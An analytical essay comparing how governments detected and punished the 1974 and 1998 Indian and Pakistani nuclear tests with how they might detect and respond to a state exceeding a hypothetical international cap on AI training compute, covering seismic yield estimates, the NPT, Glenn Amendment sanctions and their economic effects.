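# Detecting an AI holdout without a nuclear test: sanctions, tolerance and matching under uncertainty

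## What a nuclear test reveals and what an AI pause would forbid

On 11 May 1998 India exploded nuclear devices under the desert of Rajasthan. Its prime minister announced the tests the same day, seismic stations abroad recorded the shock, and governments everywhere knew within hours. Pakistan tested later that month, and the news spread just as fast. Training a powerful AI model produces no comparable signal. The training happens inside a data centre, and the result is a file of numbers that its owner can copy, encrypt or leave on a disk without telling anyone.

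This difference would matter if governments agreed to pause or cap the training of the most capable AI systems. A state might refuse to join, or join and cheat, and the others would have to respond to training they suspected but could not prove. They could impose sanctions that cut the state off from trade, finance or technology. They could tolerate the known or suspected training by choosing not to punish it, or match it by resuming their own. Governments have responded to nuclear weapons programs in all three ways, sometimes after an explosion and sometimes on suspicion alone, so the nuclear record is the obvious place to look for evidence of how doubt affects the choice.

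### The explosion as a legal marker

The main international restraint on the bomb is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Its text, which the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire any, and they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts their peaceful nuclear material to weapons. In exchange they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

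Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. An untested bomb did not qualify a state, because the definition requires an explosion. The phrase "other nuclear explosive device" also makes the device's purpose irrelevant, so a state gains nothing by describing it as a tool for digging canals.

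In *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, the political scientist Hymans (2010) traces the use of an explosion as the marker of a nuclear weapon state to a 1960s assumption that any weapons programme would end in a test. All five of the early nuclear powers had tested before they put weapons into their arsenals. Deterrence theory also supported the assumption, because a bomb doesn't deter anyone who doubts that it exists. Hymans adds a more practical advantage, which is that a test leaves little room for spin because a release of several kilotons is hard to dispute (one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

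A nuclear test is an imperfect marker. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. Small explosions can also be disputed, and according to Hymans, technical doubts have tended to arise below about 6 kilotons. For reasons like these, analysts have gradually moved towards an earlier marker, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of fissile material needed for one bomb.

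North Korea is an example of how that substitute can fail. In November 1993, US intelligence analysts estimated that the country had one or two weapons, largely because they thought it had enough plutonium. When North Korea finally tested a device in 2006, the yield was probably under 1 kiloton. Hymans concludes that it still had no working bomb and that Washington had overestimated it for more than a decade. That is a little strong, since one failed test is evidence about only one device. But his main point holds, that governments were wrong to treat having enough plutonium as the same thing as having a bomb.

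### Training runs and the units that measure them

An AI limit would almost certainly use an ingredient as its marker too, and that ingredient is the arithmetic done in training. A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In training, chips run huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at least as capable as any then known.

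"Compute" means computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Two thousand chips half as fast as an H100 make 1,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because memory and the links between chips matter too.

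The time that a run takes follows from simple division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second. They would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and 10,000 H100s would finish it in about three days.

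The 10^24 FLOP limit comes from the most detailed draft of a pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban every training run above that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. They set the limits deliberately low because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover a repeat of either run. People could keep using current AI systems.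 The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and require governments to locate existing AI chips and track new ones.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no limit on size. A state would break this agreement by failing to declare a large run. It could train an enormous model if it announced the run first, whereas under the cap that announcement would admit a violation.

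Either way, counting FLOP has the same weakness as the significant quantity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, as algorithms and data improve. Daley points out that a model can also gain abilities from extra computation when people use it, without a new training run. So a developer might stay under the limit and still build something it was meant to prevent, or exceed it and produce a weak model.

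### Holdouts, cheats and the missing treaty

India never joined the NPT, so when it tested it defied a norm that most of the world had accepted but did not break the treaty. Such a state is a holdout, whereas a member that secretly builds a bomb is a cheat. A member has accepted inspectors and declared its nuclear material, so others can compare its records with what they find and have a legal complaint if it breaches the treaty. They may have neither declarations to check nor a breach to allege when the state is a holdout.

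Members can still hinder holdouts. Under Article III of the NPT, they may not supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including those outside the treaty, unless safeguards cover the material. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, backed by sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project. They do not think a pause could survive without such measures. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

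An AI holdout is still hypothetical, because no binding international limit on AI training is in force as of early December 2026. The governments that want common rules are still asking for them. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and none of them caps training.

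China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, have agreed on less. At a summit in September they decided to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. By November the planned dialogue had grown to include methods for testing models, but still "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The "speed limit" on self-improving AI that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward in September remains a proposal, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A state that began a giant training run tomorrow would therefore not be breaking any agreement.

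### Three things governments might not know

Even if a cap existed, other governments could be unsure whether a run took place, whether it exceeded the limit, who ran it and why.

Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", since it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a lot of coordination. That is fair, but observers mostly see the installation rather than the run. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an overhead photograph does not show which of these it was used for at a given time. Detecting a run is harder still if nobody has located the cluster.

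Even when everyone accepts that a training run happened, its size may remain uncertain. Suppose analysts are confident that a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents trained a single model for three to five weeks, at 30% to 50% of the chips' peak speed. The total then lies between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap of 10^24 falls within that range, so honest analysts could disagree about whether the run exceeded it. A developer could make the total harder to estimate by spreading the work over several firms or countries, each of which would see only its own share.

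Even when a model's size is known, it can be unclear who is responsible for it. One company may own the chips, another may rent them from abroad, and the host government may or may not have known. A ministry's secret project might warrant sanctions, while a private firm that evaded its own regulators might warrant a telephone call and a prosecution. A strict cap would forbid oversized models whatever their purpose, but other governments would probably not be equally alarmed by a biology model and a general-purpose one.

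A nuclear explosion usually resolves all of this at once. The permitted number is zero, so a confirmed explosion of any size is over the limit, and a state that tests on its own territory and announces it has identified itself. But in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Daley recalls that this hampered talks on a complete test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not from technical experts. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

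Timing may be the least appreciated difference. A first test comes after the device exists but usually before there is an arsenal. Hymans estimates that India needed at least another year after May 1998 before it could credibly claim even a force it could assemble in an emergency, which gave other governments time to think. A trained model is much closer to use when training ends, and its owner can copy it in hours. Daley writes that discovering a run after that point yields "information, not a warning".

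### Who knows, and who knows that the others know

A government's own certainty is not enough for joint action, because it also has to know what the others know. An announced explosion is a public signal, because every government sees it and knows that the rest have seen it. A report from an informant inside a data centre is a private signal, which one government holds and the others must take on trust. A public signal can create what game theorists call common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

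In a toy example, two governments are each considering whether to stop selling chips to a suspect. If both stop, each gains 2 units of value. If only one stops, it loses 4, because it gives up the trade and the suspect buys from the other. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other government stops, stopping is worthwhile only if 2p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, so p must be above two thirds.

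Even if one government has an excellent source and is nearly certain that the forbidden run took place, its certainty does not raise p. If it sees only an even chance that the other will believe the run happened and act on it, stopping is worth −1, so it keeps selling. The other government may also have an excellent source and keep selling for the same reason, in which case both know about the run and neither stops selling.

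Sharing the evidence would help, but the government that shares it may expose its source, and the one that receives it may suspect a rival's motives. A public signal, such as a nuclear explosion, avoids both problems. It removes only the doubt about facts, though, and governments that agree on the facts can still want different things.

Of the three responses, sanctions depend most on shared knowledge, unless a single government controls something that the suspect cannot buy elsewhere, as may be true of the best AI chips. Tolerance is probably easier when the evidence is private, because a government can act as though it had seen nothing. After a public test, everyone can see that it has chosen not to respond.

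A government can match a rival's defection without partners. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only while each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. If so, suspicion alone could end a pause. After a false positive, a government might secretly resume training to match a defection that never happened, and its rivals could then detect a real one.

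## What instruments showed of the 1974 and 1998 tests

Seismologists abroad had no doubt that India and Pakistan had set off large explosions, but most estimated yields well below those announced. They found no trace of two devices that India said it had detonated.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. Both produce P waves, which compress the rock along their line of travel, and S waves, which shake it from side to side. Explosions produce P waves much more efficiently than S waves, and earthquakes often produce large S waves, so comparing the two waves on a single recording helps a seismologist tell an explosion from an earthquake. The waves also help to locate the source. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*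 (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains that S waves travel at about half the speed of P waves, and that each second between the two arrivals adds roughly 8 kilometres to the distance from the source.

To tell a distant explosion from an earthquake, seismologists compare two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude, mb, is measured from P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, is measured from slow waves that travel along the surface, with about 20 seconds between crests. An underground explosion is brief and starts from a small cavity, while an earthquake lasts longer and breaks a much larger area, so it puts more of its energy into slow waves. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares an American nuclear test in Nevada with a nearby earthquake. Their local magnitudes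 were almost the same, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large. For Pakistan's explosion of 28 May 1998, a monitoring centre's automatic system calculated an mb of 4.9 and an Ms of only 3.6 (Marshall, Porter and Wallis, *Seismological identification of the 1998 May 28 Pakistan nuclear test*). The comparison is harder for small events, because their 20-second waves are often too weak to measure.

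Seismologists have good reason to use more than one method. In *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (the title misdates the test of 11 May), Walter, Rodgers and colleagues (2005) studied recordings from Nilore in Pakistan, about 750 kilometres from the Indian site. The surface waves there were upside down, as if the ground had collapsed inward, probably because the explosion released strain stored in the rock, which added the equivalent of a magnitude 4 earthquake. At higher frequencies, though, the P waves were much larger relative to the S waves than in a 1995 earthquake from the same area, as expected from an explosion.

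Mine blasts are another possible source of false alarms. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) estimates that industry sets off a few hundred blasts a year of more than a kiloton. Few look like nuclear tests, partly because miners fire the charges in sequence, which typically makes the signal 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than that of a single buried charge of the same total size. But a chemical charge fired all at once, deep in hard rock, shakes the ground about as efficiently as a nuclear one, so seismic waves alone do not prove that an explosion was nuclear. In 1998 the size of the signals, the known test site and the governments' own announcements made any other explanation unlikely.

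### From magnitude to yield

To find mb, an analyst measures how far the ground moved in the first few seconds of the P wave, divides by the wave's period, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The analyst then averages the results from many stations, because readings of the same event vary. According to the National Research Council, they can differ between stations by a full unit, which is a tenfold difference in wave height, and by at least 0.3 even after corrections for each station's peculiarities.

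The link to yield is a formula that seismologists fit to explosions of known size:

mb = a + b × log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude a 1-kiloton explosion would have at that site, and b is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. According to Frontline's *Spectral defence*, b varies little from place to place, but a varies considerably. Khalturin and colleagues give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. Those values should hold for old, stable, hard rock under much of Eurasia and North America. For Nevada, where the crust is more active and absorbs more of the signal, they give a = 3.92 and b = 0.81.

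Turning the formula round gives the yield:

Y = 10^((mb − a) / b)

The US Geological Survey's revised magnitude for India's explosions of 11 May 1998 is 5.2. With the Kazakh constants, (5.2 − 4.45) / 0.75 is 1, so the yield is 10 kilotons. If the constant a is 4.05 instead of 4.45, the exponent is 1.53 and the yield is about 34 kilotons. The Nevada constants give about 38 kilotons. All three estimates use the same recording and differ only in what they assume about the rock.

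A seismologist would normally determine the value of *a* by recording an explosion of known yield at the same site, but outsiders had no such explosion for Pokhran, the Indian test range in Rajasthan. The relation between magnitude and yield still needs work even for well-studied regions. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) derived a new formula from Soviet explosions whose yields Moscow had announced.

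This uncertainty had little effect on the legal consequences in 1998, because American law tied sanctions to the detonation of a nuclear device, whatever its yield. Similar uncertainty would matter more under a cap on training compute, because whether anyone has broken the agreement would depend on the size of the run.

### Announced yields and recorded ones

The table compares the yields that the two governments announced with those that van der Vink and colleagues estimated from the recordings in 1998.

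| Test | Announced | Magnitude (mb) | Estimated from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 18 May 1974 | 1 device, 12 kt | 4.9 | about 5 kt |
| India, 11 May 1998 | 3 devices, 55 kt | 5.2 | about 12 kt (range 5–25) |
| India, 13 May 1998 | 2 devices, 0.8 kt | no signal | at most 0.1 kt |
| Pakistan, 28 May 1998 | 5 devices, 40–45 kt | 4.6 | about 10 kt |
| Pakistan, 30 May 1998 | 1 device, 15–18 kt | 4.3 | about 5 kt |

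India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it would make weapons. Instruments could not check that label, because a device meant for excavation produces the same waves as one meant for a bomb. The yield was also uncertain. Sublette's *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?* reports that Homi Sethna, who headed India's atomic energy commission at the time of the test, admitted in 1996 that the yield was much lower than the official 12 kilotons. P. K. Iyengar, second in command of the project, put it at 8 to 10 kilotons. Sublette also compared the crater with those from American cratering experiments and estimated about 8. But Toft (2003), in *De kjernefysiske prøvesprengningene i India og Pakistan (1974 og 1998)*, accepts roughly the official figure, based on data from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory. About 8 kilotons seems the best guess, because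 the crater estimate and Iyengar's account agree, but India has never published the analysis of radioactive debris that could settle the question.

The larger dispute concerns the tests of 11 May 1998. India said it had fired three devices together, of 43, 12 and 0.2 kilotons. American weapons laboratories estimated their combined yield at 15 to 25 kilotons, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Devices Tested by India and Pakistan Perplex Scientists* (1998).

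Indian scientists had two main explanations for the gap. The first was interference between waves from the two larger devices, which lay about a kilometre apart on an east–west line. At stations to the east or west, one set of waves arrived a fraction of a second after the other and partly cancelled it. On this view the true magnitude was 5.4, which is 0.2 units higher than the reported figure. The second explanation was the rock. Sikka, Roy and Basu (2002), in *Body-wave magnitude bias between Pokhran and eastern Kazakh nuclear test sites*, argued that an explosion at Pokhran registers about 0.4 units lower than the same explosion in Kazakhstan, which would reduce a from 4.45 to 4.05. If both corrections are right, the formula gives 63 kilotons, close to what India claims. Without either, it gives 10 kilotons.

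Few independent seismologists accepted the interference argument. Van der Vink and colleagues rejected it because the stations lay in many directions and recorded waves of many periods, and Douglas (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, also found the assumption unjustified. But Douglas's data offer India a little support. Sublette points out that the four stations closest to a north–south line from the site showed the biggest increase between 1974 and 1998, which is roughly what interference would produce. However, four stations are a small sample, and their readings vary a good deal.

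Comparing the two Indian tests directly avoids the argument about a. The BARC (1998) newsletter, published by the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which designed the devices, made this point in India's defence. If both explosions took place in similar rock, a cancels out and the difference in magnitude gives the ratio of the yields. Across the 12 stations in Douglas's data, the average difference was 0.37 units, so the 1998 explosions were about three times as large as the one in 1974. The 1998 total would then be about 37 kilotons if the 1974 test was 12 kilotons, or 25 if it was 8. Even with India's official figure for 1974, the 1998 total is well short of 55 kilotons, unless the interference correction is right.

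Pakistan's claims were also disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* gave the seismologist Terry Wallace's estimates as 9 to 12 kilotons for 28 May and 4 to 6 for 30 May, about a quarter of the official totals. These estimates also depend on an assumption about the rock. With the Kazakh constants, a magnitude of 4.6 would mean only 1.6 kilotons, so an estimate of 10 kilotons requires a much lower value of *a*, closer to Nevada's. Seismologists also could not check Pakistan's claim to have fired five devices on 28 May, because simultaneous explosions in one place look like a single event. Toft thinks Pakistan probably exaggerated the number.

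A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck about half an hour before the second Pakistani test, and its aftershocks hid the explosion from a seismic network in Kyrgyzstan, according to UCSD's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests*. But 51 other stations recorded the explosion.

### The disputed thermonuclear device

India's most ambitious claim was that the largest device of 11 May was thermonuclear. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion ignites a second stage that releases energy by fusing light atoms, which can make it far more powerful than a simple fission bomb. India's atomic energy chief, Rajagopala Chidambaram, said his scientists had kept the yield to 43 kilotons to avoid damaging a village 5 kilometres away. Distant stations could not measure the device separately because India fired it at the same moment as the fission bomb.

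In 2009 K. Santhanam, one of the leaders of the 1998 tests, declared publicly that the thermonuclear device's second stage had failed. He had worked for India's military research organisation, which placed instruments around the shafts. *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam 2009), written with Ashok Parthasarathi, puts the fission bomb at 25 kilotons and says that it left a crater 25 metres across. It says that a working 50-kiloton thermonuclear device should have left a crater almost 70 metres across, but that there was no crater and the winch frame above the shaft was still standing. Santhanam also recalls a meeting in late 1998 at which the national security adviser put the technical dispute to a voice vote and then sided with the Bhabha centre.

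Chidambaram and Anil Kakodkar, who then headed the atomic energy commission, replied a week later, The Hindu reported. They put the fission bomb at 15 kilotons and the thermonuclear device at 45, and said the military's instruments had produced anomalous data. The devices had been buried in different kinds of rock, so the craters were not comparable. Rock samples from the thermonuclear site also contained manganese-54 and sodium-22 in amounts that the two men attributed to fusion.

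The outside seismic estimates do not fully support Santhanam, whose figure for the fission bomb alone is at the top of the range that van der Vink and colleagues give for the day's total yield. The Bhabha centre's case also has gaps. It calculated a yield of 50 kilotons partly by assuming that debris filled a cavity 40 metres in radius, although its boreholes reached only 32 metres from the centre. Sublette calculates that the smaller radius would give about 32 kilotons, and considers a partial success most plausible. A full analysis of the debris might settle the dispute, but it would also reveal the design, so India has good reason to keep it secret.

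### The silence of 13 May

India announced two more explosions on 13 May, with a total yield of 0.8 kilotons. No outside station recorded them. The formula gives an expected magnitude of about 4.4 for that yield, or 4.0 with the lower constant that Indian scientists prefer. Van der Vink and colleagues calculated from the Nilore station's very clear recording two days earlier that it should have detected anything above about magnitude 2.5 from that site. That magnitude corresponds to roughly 10 tons of explosive in hard rock. India said it had used a sand dune, and loose sand muffles an explosion, but van der Vink's group still put the upper limit at 100 tons after making a generous allowance for this. Another group of seismologists, whose work Sublette describes, allowed up to 300 tons in sand, which is well under half the yield India claimed.

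American opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a 1996 agreement to ban all nuclear explosions, took the lack of a signal as proof that the monitoring network did not work. The network was designed to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton or more, so it could have missed one of 0.8 kilotons and still met its design target. But a dozen specialists told the journal Science that it should easily have detected an explosion of that size, and most thought 100 to 200 tons would have been enough for detection. Some suspected that India had set off only chemical explosives in an experiment with no nuclear chain reaction.

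Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) claims more in its headline than the recordings support. A missing signal limits how large the yield could have been, but it cannot distinguish an invented test from a real device that misfired. India later published radiation readings and a photograph of a small crater in the sand. Inspectors usually expect governments to hide tests, but in this case India announced two that nobody else could detect.

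### Certainty after the event

None of these instruments could show that India was about to test. American intelligence agencies had watched the Pokhran range for years but missed the preparations in May 1998, so other governments had no chance to talk India out of the tests and could only decide how to respond.

Pakistan's tests were expected. India had just tested, other governments were watching closely, and the American Institute of Physics noted that Pakistan made little effort to hide its preparations from satellites. Another hint came when the Nilore seismic station, which Pakistan's nuclear centre helped to run, stopped transmitting two hours before the first explosion. Foreign governments therefore had strong advance evidence of Pakistan's tests and almost none of India's, although the explosions were equally obvious.

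### Is fissile material enough?

A government that wants earlier warning has to choose an earlier marker, such as the significant quantity. Hymans traces the case for an earlier marker to the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who made it in 1979 with Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter. They argued that safeguards are useful only if they give other countries time to act. A government that could assemble a bomb within days or hours leaves no such time, and it can threaten its neighbours much as a nuclear power would, so "in effect it has" nuclear weapons already. Later advocates, among them Henry Sokolski, concluded that the NPT should forbid non-nuclear states from holding a significant quantity of fissile material, or even from running plants that could produce one quickly.

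Outsiders usually cannot inspect an arsenal, so they need another marker that a state has become nuclear. Hymans chooses the nuclear test because he thinks it leads to the fewest mistakes. Fissile material is much harder to observe than an explosion, which leaves room for guesswork and political pressure, and many programmes lack the engineering and organisation to turn it into a weapon. He also fears that using fissile material as the marker would encourage proliferation. Weak states could claim nuclear status easily, and Japan, which has plenty of plutonium, might come to accept a label it had never chosen.

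North Korea is his main example. American officials treated having plutonium as having a bomb, and they were probably also wrong about how much plutonium the country had. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of documents, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. In 2005 James Kelly, until recently the State Department's senior official for East Asia, had said that a North Korean test "would just tell us what we already know". North Korea held its first test the next year, and it was the weakest first test by any country. A second test, in 2009, seems to have gone better, though American intelligence called it only "probably" nuclear. Four more followed between 2013 and 2017, and the last, above magnitude 6, left no serious doubt that North Korea could build a powerful device.

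Israel is the obvious problem for a rule that relies on tests, because it has probably had usable nuclear weapons since 1973, and perhaps since 1967, apparently without ever testing one. Under its policy of opacity, it neither tests nor admits to having the weapons others believe it has. Some scholars expected other countries to copy this policy. Hymans doubts that they will, because India, Pakistan and North Korea all later tested and South Africa gave up its bombs. Shire (2010), in *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis*, agrees with him about using tests as the marker but disagrees about the appeal of Israel's example. She suggests that Iran might reasonably conclude that an untested bomb would bring regional influence with less risk of isolation or war.

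The National Academies' *Potential Impact of Foreign Testing* points out that South Africa built six simple uranium weapons without a nuclear test, and that other technically competent states could do the same if they obtained the uranium. If no country tested, the National Academies would expect thermonuclear weapons to remain largely with the countries that already have them. The absence of a test is therefore decent evidence that a newcomer has no hydrogen bomb, but weak evidence that it has no nuclear weapon at all.

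For such cases, Hymans proposes looking at who runs the programme. A military that plans a surprise attack has a reason to skip testing, whereas civilian agencies usually want proof that the weapon works. Of the ten states he counts as having acquired nuclear weapons, every one with a civilian-run programme tested before it deployed them, but only three or four of the six with military-run programmes did. He would keep the test as the marker, make an exception where there is direct and incontrovertible evidence of an untested arsenal, and add an asterisk to any military-run programme with enough fissile material. Shire seems right to object that ten cases are too few to support the pattern and that civilian and military roles are hard to separate in Iran.

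Hymans makes a good case that tests are the more accurate marker. He does less to answer Wohlstetter, who was more concerned with the danger of finding out too late. A government that waits for a test will make fewer false accusations, but it may lose its chance to prevent the bomb. The same trade-off would arise with AI, where Wohlstetter's argument is stronger because a trained model is ready for use almost at once.

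### What an explosion leaves open

When a state announces a test and seismic stations record an explosion of several kilotons at its test site, other governments know that the state has a working device and when it went off. Other governments can tell whose device it was even without an announcement. The Soviet Union kept its first test quiet, but foreign intelligence soon detected it.

A state with a working device is still some way from having an arsenal. It has to make warheads that are small and reliable enough for its aircraft or missiles, and the yield of one explosion is poor evidence of its progress. According to Santhanam, India had deployed its fission design on several kinds of delivery vehicle by 2009 but had not turned its thermonuclear design into a weapon.

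Intentions are even harder to infer. After 1974, other governments knew that India could build a nuclear explosive, and India had assured them that it would not build weapons. It then went 24 years without another test. Nobody could have used the seismic record to predict that gap or to tell whether India was holding back or quietly preparing an arsenal.

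## How governments responded after India and Pakistan tested

No government doubted that India had set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974, but governments disagreed about how to respond. Canada reacted first, suspending nuclear cooperation with India four days after the test. It had supplied the reactor near Bombay that made the plutonium, on India's promise of peaceful use. India argued that the test was a peaceful explosion and therefore a peaceful use. Canada rejected this argument and ended the cooperation in 1976.

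The United States had supplied heavy water for the same reactor, so it had a similar complaint, but it did much less. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought that scolding India in public would not undo the test. The United States kept supplying uranium to the power station at Tarapur.

Most of the lasting measures were meant to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1975 seven exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller and Scheinman, in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, describe its guidelines as a code of conduct. Members would insist on international safeguards for their nuclear exports and hold back the most sensitive technology. France took part even though it was still a holdout from the NPT itself.

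The US Congress also wrote two penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off aid to countries that imported uranium enrichment technology without full safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 did the same to non-nuclear-weapon states that exploded a nuclear device. One law used an early marker and the other used a test, the same choice that later divided Wohlstetter and Hymans. Pakistan was penalized first, in 1979, when President Jimmy Carter found it in violation of the Symington Amendment because it was secretly building an enrichment plant, according to the Arms Control Association. India escaped the Glenn Amendment because it had tested in 1974, three years before the law passed.

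The United States did eventually penalize India. A 1978 law made American nuclear cooperation conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, and Miller and Scheinman note that this ended cooperation with India. The ban lasted until 2008, far longer than the main sanctions that followed the 1998 tests. It depended on India's continuing refusal to admit inspectors to all its nuclear facilities rather than on a single event.

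### An automatic penalty

By 1998 the Glenn Amendment was section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), it required the president to tell Congress and impose sanctions "forthwith" if he determined that a non-nuclear-weapon state had detonated a nuclear explosive device. The law used the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it covered India and Pakistan, although neither had joined the treaty.

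The threshold was very low, since a device counted if its makers had designed it to release more energy from nuclear reactions than a pound of TNT releases. Doubts about the explosions of 13 May made no legal difference because President Bill Clinton's order cited only the explosions of 11 May.

The law required seven sanctions:

- an end to most foreign aid
- an end to arms sales
- an end to military financing
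- no credit or guarantees from American government agencies
- American opposition to loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF)
- a ban on American banks lending to the offending government
- a ban on exporting certain goods and technology

The president could delay these sanctions for 30 days if he certified that imposing them at once would harm national security. He could not waive them on his own authority, and the law had no provision for ending them, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift them.

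Rather than use the delay, Clinton signed the order against India on 13 May and the order against Pakistan on 30 May, each two days after that country's first tests. No president had used the law before, and officials had no regulations for carrying it out. They announced the details of the sanctions on 18 June. On 19 November, after Clinton had begun to ease the sanctions, the Commerce Department published its list of Indian and Pakistani organisations that could not freely buy American goods.

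The United States imposed sanctions quickly in 1998 at least as much because of the law as because of the evidence. India's explosion in 1974 was just as certain, and the United States did very little. The certainty mattered in 1998 because the law still required the president to make a finding, and he could hardly refuse after two governments had announced their tests. Under a cap on AI training, doubt about the size of a training run would make such a finding easier to avoid.

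Other governments also moved quickly. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, count fourteen countries that suspended aid programmes. Only Japan's cuts were large, and they included $1.2 billion in development loans to India. On 12 June the G-8, a group of seven rich democracies and Russia, agreed to oppose new international loans to both countries except for humanitarian purposes. The United States needed that support because it held less than 18% of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank, and even the seven democracies together held only about 45%. But no other country followed the United States in adding new controls on exports with both civilian and military uses.

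In Resolution 1172, adopted on 6 June, the UN Security Council condemned the tests, demanded that the two countries hold no more, and urged both to join the NPT and the test ban treaty without conditions. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). The Council also called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and not to deploy any, as *UN Security Council's request on India and Pakistan to stop nuclear-weapon tests* records. It imposed no sanctions of its own. Neither country has joined either treaty, and both have built arsenals, but neither has tested again.

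### What the sanctions cost

India lost little American aid because it received little. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* puts the planned development aid for 1998 at about $54 million, two thirds of which was exempt from the sanctions. Trade finance was a bigger loss. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to buyers of American goods, had about $500 million of business under way with India and expected that the sanctions could eventually block another $3.5 billion in exports. The World Bank postponed about $1 billion in loans but kept paying out money it had already promised. Its projects in India usually ran for four to eight years, so the postponement would have taken years to have much effect.

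Private investors reacted sooner. Morrow and Carriere found that $4.2 billion less capital flowed into India between April and June 1998 than in the same months of 1997, a fall equal to about 1% of national output. India made up the loss by selling more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad.

The sanctions were only one cause of the fall, since Asia was also in a financial crisis and investors disliked the Indian government's budget. Morrow and Carriere try to separate these causes by looking at when the stock market moved. Indian shares fell almost 10% relative to the rest of Asia just after the US government published the details of its sanctions, and rose about 12% on the same measure when the Senate voted to exempt farm credits. These movements are good evidence that investors cared about the sanctions. But Indian shares didn't recover after Clinton lifted most of the sanctions,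 and Morrow and Carriere conclude that the Indian government's economic policy did more damage.

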